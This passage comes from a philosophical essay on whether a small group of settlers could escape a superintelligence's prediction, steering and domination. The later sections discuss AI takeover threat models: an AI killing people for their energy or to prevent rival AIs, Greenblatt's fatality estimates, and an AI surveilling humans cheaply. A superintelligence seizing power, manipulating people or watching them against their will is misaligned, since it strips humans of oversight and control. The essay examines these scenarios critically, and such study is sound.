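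Ivanković and Moles think there is little moral difference between intending effects and merely foreseeing them when the effects are this predictable. They cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged foreseen harms as if they were intended, but usually didn't do the same for benefits. The settlers might well blame the superintelligence equally whether it intended a harm or only foresaw it.

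If the settlers put up a wall against the noise, that might be enough against a superintelligence that cared only about cost, but one that was trying to drive them out would try something else. A superintelligence that steers people is also far more likely to get the particular result it wants. Suppose 1,024 routes cost the same and only one of them would make the settlers leave. A superintelligence that ignored the settlers would pick that route by chance about 0.1 per cent of the time, while one that wanted them gone would pick it every time, even if both had the same forecasts.

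*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building an AI on this distinction. The AI would forecast the effects of actions, including publishing its own forecasts, but would have no stake in what happened. Its training would never reward a forecast for its effects. Its makers would label most training texts as claims that somebody made, so that it would learn to explain people's goals instead of adopting them. A separate program, with rules that people could inspect, would withhold forecasts likely to cause harm.

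The researchers prove, under certain assumptions, that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor by accident is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well in training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that both numbers should be small, which would make such an accident unlikely, but they haven't measured either for a real system. The proof doesn't cover people who use an honest predictor to do harm, so a vindictive government could still use one to plan how to steer the settlers.

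Self-fulfilling forecasts are a harder case. Suppose five settlers leave if the predictor announces that few will, but 140 leave if it announces that most will, because the announcement causes a panic. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to the separate program and its published rules. Announcing nothing is also an option, but that would have its own effect, and perhaps 30 would leave. In this case the unavoidability argument is right that something has to choose among the settlers' futures, although it need not be the predictor.

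A benevolent superintelligence could not be disinterested in this way. If it cares whether the settlers starve, its forecasts about them will affect what it does, so the step from foreseeing their future to selecting it usually holds. The argument is therefore stronger for a superintelligence that cares about people, which is the kind they would most like to have, than for one that doesn't.

### General rules instead of personal help

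Yudkowsky suggests that a benevolent superintelligence could help without running people's lives by improving the rules of the world and then leaving individuals alone. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own purposes. They would work like a legal system in which courts follow precedent so that people can plan around the law. Gravity is predictable in the same way. People know it has no exceptions, so engineers learn to build aeroplanes that work with it instead of praying for an exception.

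This would restore the link between effort and results. Under a rule that gives everybody $1,000,000, shown in the last column of the earlier table, each dollar you earn leaves you a dollar richer. Guidance would remain, though, because the superintelligence would still foresee many of the effects of the rules it chose. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* asks whether the AI would still determine everything unless the world were simple enough for people to plan better than the AI could.

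How much a superintelligence could guide the settlers by choosing their rules depends partly on how many sets of rules it could choose from. If each of the 150 settlers will either stay or leave, there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible results, or about 10⁴⁵. A superintelligence that could steer every settler separately could choose any of these results. If it could only choose one of 1,024 sets of rules and then had to stop intervening, it could bring about at most 1,024 of them, which gives it no more choice than deciding separately for ten settlers. It would also have to predict how each person would respond to the rules years later, and chaos and chance would make those forecasts much worse. It could probably foresee how many people would be hungry under each set of rules, but not which of the settlers' grandchildren would leave.

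That limit holds only if the rules are short. Every optional detail doubles the number of versions, so 150 yes-or-no details would in principle give the superintelligence as many sets of rules to choose from as there are results. Another commenter worries that the rules people want would be too complicated to work without an intelligence to interpret them. For example, enforcing a rule that nobody in the valley may starve requires somebody to distinguish starvation from voluntary fasting. Yudkowsky replies that people can predict human judges fairly well because judges reason in similar ways to them, but accepts that this would be harder with a mind much smarter than ours. He thinks modern legal systems already fail the test, because nobody can know all the laws.

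Stable rules therefore make guidance more general but don't remove it. The most attractive rule for the settlers would be that the superintelligence never interferes in the valley. It would adopt that rule knowing roughly how many people there would die of treatable diseases. To keep the rule, it would have to ignore a forecast that a particular child was about to die of one.

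## Whether a foreseen or arranged choice is still one's own

Suppose the superintelligence foresees that a settler will decide to leave the valley, and arranges the seemingly chance meeting that leads to the decision. The settler thinks it over for weeks, feels no pressure from anyone and never regrets going. It isn't obvious what the settler has lost, if anything. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about similar cases, in which neuroscientists or a goddess take the superintelligence's place.

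### The comparison with physics

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks that being foreseen does not by itself make a choice any less one's own. The laws of physics already govern every movement of a settler's body, yet the settler still decides to mend the fence. In *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, the 2024 post that led to the dispute about proofs, Nesov argues that the settler still makes the decision even if a superintelligence can simulate them.

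Nesov also compares the superintelligence to a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A good compiler may rearrange the instructions until nobody would recognise the original code, which the programmer may since have deleted. What the machine does still follows from what the programmer wrote. Similarly, a superintelligence might simulate a settler more faithfully than the settler's own neurons do, and the decisions would still be the settler's.

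One commenter accepts this but doesn't find it very useful. If a superintelligence could always steer the settler by arranging circumstances, the immediate cause of each decision would still lie in the settler, but the ultimate cause would lie elsewhere, and the settler's efforts would in practice serve somebody else's goals. The comparison with physics fails here because physics has no goals.

Nesov replies that a person under manipulation that strong is no longer there to make decisions. The commenter asks what the person has lost, and whether it would return if the superintelligence vanished. A cult member who repeats whatever the leader says has in some sense stopped deciding, but chose to obey and could choose to stop. Nesov's reply fits someone whose brain has been rewritten much better than someone influenced by an arranged meeting. The settler who left in the spring had the same memories,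 tastes and friends as before, so it would be strange to say that the settler was no longer there to make the decision.

### Decisions across many possible lives

Nesov gave a fuller answer a year later, in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025). It starts with a computer program, whose code determines what it will do with every possible input. A machine that did anything else would be running a different program. People are harder to define this way because events change them, so the same child could grow up to be a monk or a smuggler.

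Nesov therefore considers every life the person could have led, in full detail and under every possible influence. The person's actions in each life depend on what happens in it, but the collection of lives is the same whichever one actually occurs, just as a program's code is the same whichever input it receives.

Nesov then proposes discarding the histories in which something corrupts the person, for example by rewriting their brain. Some of the remaining histories might contain no superintelligence and no exceptionally skilled swindlers. In others, the person might gain slightly better ways of thinking. He would judge what the person would legitimately decide by what they decide across all the remaining histories.

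Nesov leaves open how to combine the histories, but the simplest way would be to count them. Suppose 1,000 histories remain, and the settler leaves the valley in 920 of them. Leaving is then the settler's own decision, even if the superintelligence foresaw it. If the settler leaves in only 80, and the superintelligence arranged events to match one of those 80, then leaving was largely the superintelligence's doing, even if every conversation along the way was honest. If the settler leaves in 500, counting doesn't settle the question. This method partly answers the commenter. As in the second view of the $250 gift, the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise.

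Somebody also has to decide which influences corrupt people. Nesov would leave this mostly to the person within the histories, so that the standard and the people who apply it support each other. But more than one standard could meet that condition. If a charismatic preacher appears in half of the histories, the versions of the settler who grew up without the preaching might call it corrupting, while those who grew up with it might call it enlightening. Starting from the first group excludes the preacher, and starting from the second does not. Both results are stable, so something other than the settler's own judgment has to determine which one holds.

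On this account, a superintelligence can't make the settler's decisions for them, however clever it is. If it supplied the answer itself, it would no longer be finding out what the settler would decide. The settler has to make the decision, even if only in histories that the superintelligence imagines. Nesov finds this reassuring because people always remain necessary to their own decisions. But a superintelligence could consult an imagined settler after the real one had died, and Nesov accepts that the idea does little to keep anyone in existence.

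A commenter on the 2025 post worries that people who defer to an AI will stop practising skills such as resisting short-term urges. Settlers who farm without an AI would at least keep practising those skills.

### An intervener who never acts

Many people would say that the settler left freely only if the settler could have stayed. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the closely related principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

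In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against what Black wants, Black will use a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain, whichever would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt concludes that having no alternative excuses people only if it is the sole reason they acted. He adds that a machine could take Black's place.

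A superintelligence might similarly plan a settler's whole life and stand ready to correct any departure from the plan. Suppose the settler faces 1,000 important decisions and would make 990 of them as planned without intervention. On Frankfurt's view, the settler is responsible for those 990, although the settler couldn't tell which they were. But in Frankfurt's example, Black has no influence on why Jones wants what he wants. The example therefore doesn't cover a superintelligence that spends years shaping the settler's reasons in advance and then never needs to step in.

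Other philosophers doubt that the example works even for Black. *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes an objection by Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet. Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a twitch of the face. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. People who think determinism rules out responsibility then have no reason to call Jones responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could have surprised Black, so he had an alternative.

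The philosopher Derk Pereboom answers with a case in which the intervener doesn't need to predict anything. Joe is thinking of cheating on his taxes. He can decide against it only if he first pays serious attention to the moral reasons, and even then he might cheat. Unknown to Joe, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that will make him cheat if it detects that level of attention. Joe never pays that much attention, so he cheats and the device does nothing. Nothing determined his choice in advance, because he could have become attentive at any moment. But Pereboom thinks Joe is to blame, because he had no idea that becoming attentive would have spared him blame. A superintelligence could guard the valley in a similar way, intervening only if somebody asked about the road out.

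Compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, don't have to rely on Frankfurt. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls his strategy bad, and keeps the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. On that view, the settlers are responsible for staying only if the guard leaves them a real alternative.

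### Professor Plum

Pereboom's best-known argument is about controllers who do shape people's reasons. In all four of its cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts in character, none of his desires is irresistible, he approves of the desires he acts on, and he responds to reasons, including moral ones. Leading compatibilists have proposed these conditions as enough for acting freely. McKenna summarises the cases in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, and they have rough counterparts in the valley.

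| Case | What makes Plum decide to kill | Counterpart in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists produce each of his mental states by a radio-like device | A superintelligence produces a settler's thoughts through an implant |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him with a tendency to reason selfishly, then left him alone | It designs a settler's character before birth |
| 3 | His family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist | A visitor persuades the settlers to raise their children in a certain way |
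| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true | Nobody plans anything |

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He argues that no case differs from the one before it in any way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. He uses "responsible" to mean deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good.

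He doesn't think chance would help. Suppose a settler's moral reasons for staying exactly balance their selfish reasons for leaving, and a random event in the brain tips the balance. Then nothing about the settler decided whether they stayed. If he is right, dice and Geiger counters would make the settlers harder to predict without making their choices any more their own.

The third case resembles an example Kane takes from *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members can do whatever they want, because their founder has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. Nobody coerces or punishes them, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth. Kane thinks their wills are not their own, because somebody else created their purposes. But the settlers would presumably also raise their children to enjoy farming and not to miss the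 town. If Kane's complaint applies to every successful upbringing, it is no special reason to object to a superintelligence.

Some compatibilists reply that the cases are not alike. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that Plum isn't acting intentionally at all in the first case, where he is controlled directly. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, calls replies of this kind "soft-line", meaning they hold Plum responsible in some cases but not others. The reply about direct control wouldn't help much with a superintelligence that worked through traders and leaflets, because settlers who read a leaflet and make up their minds are clearly acting intentionally.

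McKenna thinks soft-line replies only postpone the problem, because a critic can amend the story until Plum meets whatever condition he was missing. He prefers to run the argument backwards, starting with the fourth case, in which Plum is an ordinary man who grew up normally and can feel remorse or pride. Someone undecided about determinism should treat it as an open question whether this Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases are alike, it is an open question in the first case too. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that the manipulated Plum lacks responsibility, and doesn't claim to have proved that he is responsible.

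Pereboom and McKenna reach opposite conclusions, but they agree that manipulation can affect responsibility in the same way as ordinary causes. If they are right and determinism is true, the settlers are no less responsible because a superintelligence arranged their lives. On Pereboom's view, they never had the kind of free will that responsibility requires, though he thinks people without it can still deliberate, behave morally and find life meaningful. On McKenna's, they may have free will even in an arranged life. Someone who thinks the settlers lose something by the arrangement must either find a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes or identify a loss other than responsibility.

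### A life planned before birth

The philosopher Alfred Mele gives another example, in which nobody interferes with the person after conception. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the state of a deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg to create. She creates it in a woman, and the child, Ernie, grows into a self-controlled adult. Thirty years later, he thinks carefully and does what brings the event about.

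The example is awkward for Nesov's construction, which is a way to find corruption within a person's possible lives. Diana corrupts none of those lives, because she chooses which person will exist and therefore the whole set of possible lives at once. By that standard, Ernie's decision is entirely his own.

Fischer (2011), in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, also thinks Diana's plan makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility. If two ordinary parents had conceived Ernie with an equally specific intention about what he would do at 30, their intention would seem irrelevant to whether he was responsible for doing it. Fischer sees no reason to treat Diana's intention differently. Other compatibilists accept that Ernie isn't free but say he differs from the rest of us because somebody planned his action and made sure it would happen.

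A superintelligence bound by physical law would fall between the parents and the goddess. Suppose it ran a fertility clinic and chose among ten embryos for a couple from the valley. It might expect the child's chance of leaving at age 30 to range from 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the embryo. If it wanted the child to leave, it could do no better at that stage than pick the embryo with a 30 per cent chance. To get near Diana's certainty, it would have to keep steering the child for decades, which would give the settlers many more chances to notice.

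### The kindly master

Physics also differs from a superintelligence in that it isn't anyone's master, even though an avalanche can destroy the village. Philip Pettit is the leading modern defender of the republican view of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome. On this view, domination, or having a master, makes you unfree even if nobody ever interferes with you.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a master who has the legal right to whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. Republican philosophers consider these slaves unfree because they still have a master, although they would have a good deal of freedom if freedom meant only that nobody interferes.

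Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) starts its account of the domination of a person with particular choices. A choice consists of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person. For example, a settler might choose between staying, moving to town and moving to another valley. A superintelligence that could block the road to either place at will would dominate the settler in that choice.

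The power must also be arbitrary, which in this theory means that the people affected don't control it. A kind and consistent ruler can therefore hold arbitrary power. Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, arguing that even if a benevolent one consulted people before acting, they would not be free unless they could stop it when its reasons failed to convince them. He compares people who couldn't stop it to the pets of kind owners.

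On the republican view, the settlers would be unfree even if the superintelligence left the valley alone for 200 years. Sparrow also points to practical harms. People in a superintelligence's power have a reason to flatter it, and worrying about how it will react makes it harder for them to plan. But those harms depend on knowing about the superintelligence. If the settlers' great-grandchildren had never heard of it, they might feel no fear, but on the republican view they would be just as unfree.

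In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov describes a similar future as likely. People would live well on a small share of the universe's resources, with no prospect of becoming as powerful as the AIs in charge. Nesov thinks a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims, so that people's decisions remained their own. This is compatible with Pettit's view, because the settlers could make all their own decisions while the superintelligence decided whether they could go on doing so.

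### Power that nobody could remove

Moen describes a rival view, held by Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, on which you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you, so unused power makes nobody unfree. Someone who holds this view can still worry that the superintelligence will change its mind. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it starts interfering in the valley, the chance that it will do so within 50 years is about 40 per cent. The two views conflict most clearly when that chance is zero.

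Sparrow considers an AI that is certain never to want to act against people. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would remain free only if its design made it unable to act against them, presumably by making it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would be a real agent.

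Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in anybody's life, and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone convinced by Sparrow should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. People who hope that God exists must reject some part of the argument. This won't trouble somebody who is happy to hope for a universe without God, but it shows that the republican test rules out even a perfectly good God who never intervenes.

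Luck also doubts that limits on desire would stop an AI from being an agent. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than full agents.

If the power to interfere is enough for domination, the settlers also dominate one another, whether or not a superintelligence exists, because any ten of them acting together could overpower an eleventh. A republican can answer that the rest of the village would stop the ten. But nobody in the valley could stop a settler's 149 neighbours if they all acted together.

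If every arrangement fails a test, the settlers can't use that test to choose among them. It would be more useful to ask what the superintelligence would lose by interfering. Suppose one superintelligence has only decided to leave the valley alone, while another has promised to do so and would lose the cooperation of several powerful governments if it broke its promise. The settlers could not remove either from power, but they would be safer from interference under the second.

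## The argument that a small group would be ignored

A superintelligence might leave the settlers alone without having promised to, because they don't interest it. People who expect this often compare humans to ants. We are far more intelligent than ants and could destroy almost any colony we come across, but hardly anyone studies a particular colony or tries to influence what it does.

### Why a superintelligence might not bother

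If the settlers can't threaten a superintelligence and own nothing it needs, even a little attention to them would be wasted. They wouldn't need to hide well or behave unpredictably, because the superintelligence wouldn't be looking for them.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, holds a version of this view. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he argued that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can cooperate or compete with. He said that frogs are interested in other frogs, and he expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another. He added that being smarter than ants doesn't make people kill them all.

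In a speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Schmidhuber also argued that AIs would look beyond the Earth, because most resources are in space and the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expected AIs to spread across the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. An AI with plans on that scale would seem to have little use for a mountain valley where a small group lived.

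Schmidhuber has also made nearly the opposite prediction, as the headline of The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) suggests. He proposed building an AI whose only goal was to find simple explanations for what it observed, and thought it would value people because they produce science and art. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could meet that goal much better with machines that turn a short number into complicated data and then reveal the number.

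If they are right, such an AI has no reason to protect the settlers, but also less reason to study them. Schmidhuber's two predictions could both come true if AIs found people interesting only until they understood them. The AI would then stop paying attention to the settlers only after it had built a good target model of them.

### Land, energy and rivals

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* replies to people who expect an indifferent AI to leave them alone. Such an AI would still want matter and energy, and people depend on both. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. That one-off gain is tiny compared with the Sun's output, but the AI can take both, and it gains by stripping the valley whenever the valley contains more energy than it takes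 to collect. The settlers would also freeze if the AI left the valley alone but collected all the Sun's light before it reached the Earth.

Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be much easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter doubts that humans would be the main worry, since a superintelligence would be far better than humans at building its successors.

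This second reason applies only weakly to 150 farmers without computers. They would still die if the AI dealt with the danger indiscriminately, such as by heating the whole planet. It might also take into account what their descendants could build. The first reason applies to them fully, because their land contains as much energy per square metre as anyone else's.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

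Yudkowsky works out the cost of leaving the Earth its sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth lit, it must leave a gap as large as the Earth appears from the Sun. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the share of sunlight it gives up is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

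or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault is about $77.

Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. If he spent $77 on every possible project, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion, and there are many more than that. Yudkowsky's point is that a small expense matters only to someone who wants what it buys. An AI that didn't care about the Earth would do slightly better by capturing the sunlight that would otherwise reach it.

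This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system. It doesn't show that an AI would want all the sunlight, which Yudkowsky argues separately. He argues that companies train AI systems on harder and harder problems, which rewards systems that keep going when others would stop. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

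The settlers would therefore need every superintelligence to ignore them. If there were ten, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of ignoring them, the chance that all ten did would be about 35 per cent.

The settlers' 17 hectares of houses and gardens receive about 1.5 parts in 10¹⁹ of the Sun's output, far less than the Earth as a whole. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is less than three millionths of a cent. But to leave the settlers as they are, the AI would have to keep most of the planet warm, because if it spared only the light that reaches them, the air around the valley would freeze.

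Keeping the settlers alive some other way would take much less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so the 150 settlers would need 15 kilowatts, plus whatever it took to grow their food and heat their shelter. They would survive, but they would lose their valley and depend on the AI's care.

### Whether the settlers could pay their way

Ants have skills that would be useful to us, but we can't explain a job to an ant or make an agreement with it. An essay published by AI Impacts argues that this is a larger obstacle to trade than ants' weakness. Even if we could take anything ants have, trade could create new value. The settlers can talk and keep promises, so their weakness alone wouldn't rule out trade.

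They would also need to offer something that the superintelligence couldn't get elsewhere with fewer resources. Some people think the economic law of comparative advantage guarantees this. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the law but points out that it assumes both sides continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but owners did not always find it profitable to feed them.

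Suppose a settler can live off one field and still have time to weave baskets that the AI values at 200 kg of barley a year. If a robot could grow 5,000 kg a year on the same field, the AI would gain far more by taking the field than by trading. Trade protects the settlers only if something stops the AI from taking what it wants, such as another power or the AI's own scruples.

### A very slight concern for people

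Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks those scruples are more likely than Soares does. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent rather than 99.

Christiano points out that humans care at least a little about creatures too weak to affect them. He thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on protecting what such creatures want, while an AI might spare people even if it were willing to spend only a trillionth. Humans are the only example we have of an intelligent species, and they are more than a million times kinder than that, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would be less kind than a trillionth. He also sees little in training that would remove such slight kindness and some pressure to instill it, because people reward AIs for being kind.

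Soares replies that there are many ways to care about weak creatures, most of which might not suit the creatures. If he could spend $5 on giving all the fish in the world what they want, he might do it, but he would rather spend it on helping them become something better. An AI with similar impulses might keep people alive but remake them. Christiano answers that someone trying to help normally notices when the recipients hate the help and tries something else. Soares says the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to change people instead of killing them. That would be a poor result for the settlers, because the AI's interest in them would keep them alive but end their way of life.

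Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that AIs have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation they met later, would compensate them for it. He allows a 20 per cent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to such a small task. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent.

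After adding other dangers, including deaths during the takeover, he estimates a 25 per cent chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that the AIs would care about people at least slightly. One reader who accepts much of the reasoning puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. They argue that if training had made the AIs care about people properly, the AIs probably wouldn't have taken over. If training had half succeeded, the AIs might prefer crude simulated people who praised them all day. Replacing the 85 per cent with 12 lowers the result from 70 per cent to about 10.

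Another reader objects, in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a slight share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. If saving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, an AI would do it only if it wanted the Earth more than that galaxy. Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, and that even people who try hard to do the most good wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The objection still shows that a vague fondness for people would not be enough.

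An AI that was willing to pay might also choose the cheapest way of satisfying its concern. Greenblatt ranks the options roughly as follows.

| What the AI preserves | Share of its eventual resources | What the settlers would keep |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | Probably less than a billionth | Their lives and possibly the valley |
| Living people, perhaps in shelters | Less than preserving the Earth | Their lives |
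| Digital copies of people | Perhaps a trillionth | Depends on whether a copy of a settler is the settler |

Only the first option resembles being ignored. Soares mentions an even less comforting version of the third option, in which the AI kills people but keeps scans of their brains in case aliens want to buy them.

### The cost of watching

If the settlers are too few to be worth much to a superintelligence, they are also too few to cost it much. Suppose it can run ten billion minds, each as capable as a person. Assigning one full-time watcher to each of the 150 settlers would take

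150 / 10,000,000,000 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸

of its capacity, or 1.5 parts in 100 million.

Yudkowsky's point about the $77 applies here as well. A low cost doesn't give the AI a reason to watch, any more than it gives the AI a reason to spare the Earth. What matters is whether watching brings it more than it costs. Suppose watching is worth *b* per person and costs *c* per person, and finding the group in the first place costs *F*. Then watching *n* people pays if

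*n*(*b* − *c*) > *F*.

If *F* is zero, the size of the group makes no difference, because only whether *b* is greater than *c* matters. Being few protects the settlers only by making the search not worth the effort. A superintelligence that already photographed all the land every day for other purposes would have little extra searching to do, so this protection would be weak.

An AI that neither cared about the settlers nor feared them might gain nothing by watching them, but even a little fear could make watching worthwhile. Suppose the AI would lose at least a year's worth of its entire capacity if a rival superintelligence appeared. If full-time watching could prevent the settlers from creating such a rival, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of their doing so in a given year was more than about one in 67 million. A daily photograph would be worthwhile at far lower odds.

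The AI would have to know something about the settlers to decide that they were harmless. Assuming that any small group is harmless would be a strange policy for a cautious planner, because a small group trying to build a rival would also want to look like farmers. The AI seems more likely to inspect the settlers quickly and then check on them occasionally than to ignore them completely.

These figures also bear on Soares's claim that killing people would be easier than monitoring them. Giving each of the world's eight billion people a full-time watcher would take 80 per cent of the AI's capacity, which supports his claim, but watching each person for one minute a day would take only 0.06 per cent. Soares worries about clever people who would try to defeat the monitoring. A minute a day might not catch them, but the AI could move its watchers to anyone who started buying computer chips.

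### How far people resemble ants

Ants survive alongside people partly because there are so many colonies. A builder can pour concrete over one colony without endangering ants in general. The settlers are like a single colony, so the survival of ants in general doesn't show that they would survive. People also stop ignoring ants that get into their kitchens.

Ants did not create us, either. Conitzer notes this difference in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* but sets it aside and imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. In one of his stories, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to ant colonies, and spear them. The anteaters eat some of the ants first. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they can't even grasp the idea of a farm.

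The difference that Conitzer sets aside weakens the case for being ignored. Companies train AI systems on human writing and reward them for pleasing people, whereas evolution never rewarded our ancestors for pleasing ants. A superintelligence trained this way seems less likely to be completely indifferent to its makers than we are to ants. Its interest might be kind, or it might resemble the anteater farms.

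Conitzer also suspects that many researchers who discuss superintelligence imagine a smaller gap between it and us than between us and ants. If the gap were smaller, the settlers could understand more of what the AI was doing and might be able to bargain with it. They would also be more of a threat, and so harder for the AI to ignore.

### The Amish and uncontacted peoples

Human societies provide better comparisons, since both sides can think and talk. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, live among a far more powerful society and refuse much of its technology. Lindsay Ems, who spent three years studying them, reports in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that they judge a device by what it would do to their community. One settlement adopted a deliberately bulky mobile phone that can't send texts or go online, and several workers share it.

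The larger society doesn't ignore the Amish. About 100 building crews left that settlement every day to work elsewhere. Ems also met an Amish furniture maker whose customers, mostly outsiders, had started ordering online. He began using a service that turns emails into faxes, because his business was at risk without it. The outside economy changed how he worked, though nobody had set out to change it. The same could happen to the settlers if they kept selling barley in town.

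Outsiders take an interest in the Amish and still tolerate them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't force Amish parents to send their children to school beyond the eighth grade. The judges had looked closely at how the Amish lived, and they weighed religious freedom against the one or two years of schooling at stake. The Amish won because the stronger society had a principle that protected them and gave up little by applying it. The case fits Christiano's argument about slight concern much better than the comparison with ants.

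Uncontacted peoples resemble the settlers more closely, because they avoid nearly all dealings with outsiders. Governments know roughly where many of them live, and researchers have tracked some of their villages by satellite. Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been to protect their land without initiating contact. The largest such group is thought to be the Mashco Piro, with around 750 people (Heath, 2026, *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people's territory*).

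An encounter in Brazil shows how fragile the protection of being ignored is. On 16 November 2026, about 20 Awá people living in isolation approached a village of the Guajajara, another Indigenous people, in the north-east of the country and asked for food. They probably did so because others had destroyed so much of their forest (Rao, 2026, *Uncontacted Indigenous tribe makes a rare request for food*). Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026) describes the Awá as the group considered most threatened in the world. Dunya News' *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026) lists illegal loggers, hunters and ranchers among the dangers they face.

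Peru's government blocked a proposal to protect Mashco Piro territory. Mongabay's *Peru faces hearing over threats to uncontacted Indigenous groups in the Amazon* (2026) reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held hearings in September on claims that the state had violated the rights of the Mashco Piro and two other peoples.

The loggers presumably have no interest in how the Awá live. They want the trees, which is Soares's argument on a small scale. Isolated peoples who have kept their land have often done so because somebody more powerful cared enough to draw a boundary and send guards. The comparison isn't exact, since a superintelligence could enforce its rules far better than Brazil enforces its laws. If it decided to protect the valley, no logger would get in, but a lack of interest in the people there would not lead it to make that decision.

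### Whether being ignored is an escape

If a superintelligence never notices the settlers, it doesn't locate, predict or steer them, so they have escaped in three of the four senses. If it notices and studies them but then loses interest, they have escaped only in the sense that it doesn't steer them. In both cases it could still interfere whenever it chose, so they remain dominated.

If no strangers arrived for a year, the settlers would find it very hard to tell whether the superintelligence had forgotten them, was watching them from orbit or was quietly turning strangers away, because all three would look the same from the valley. They might be as unable to recognise what surrounded them as Conitzer's ants are to recognise an anteater farm.

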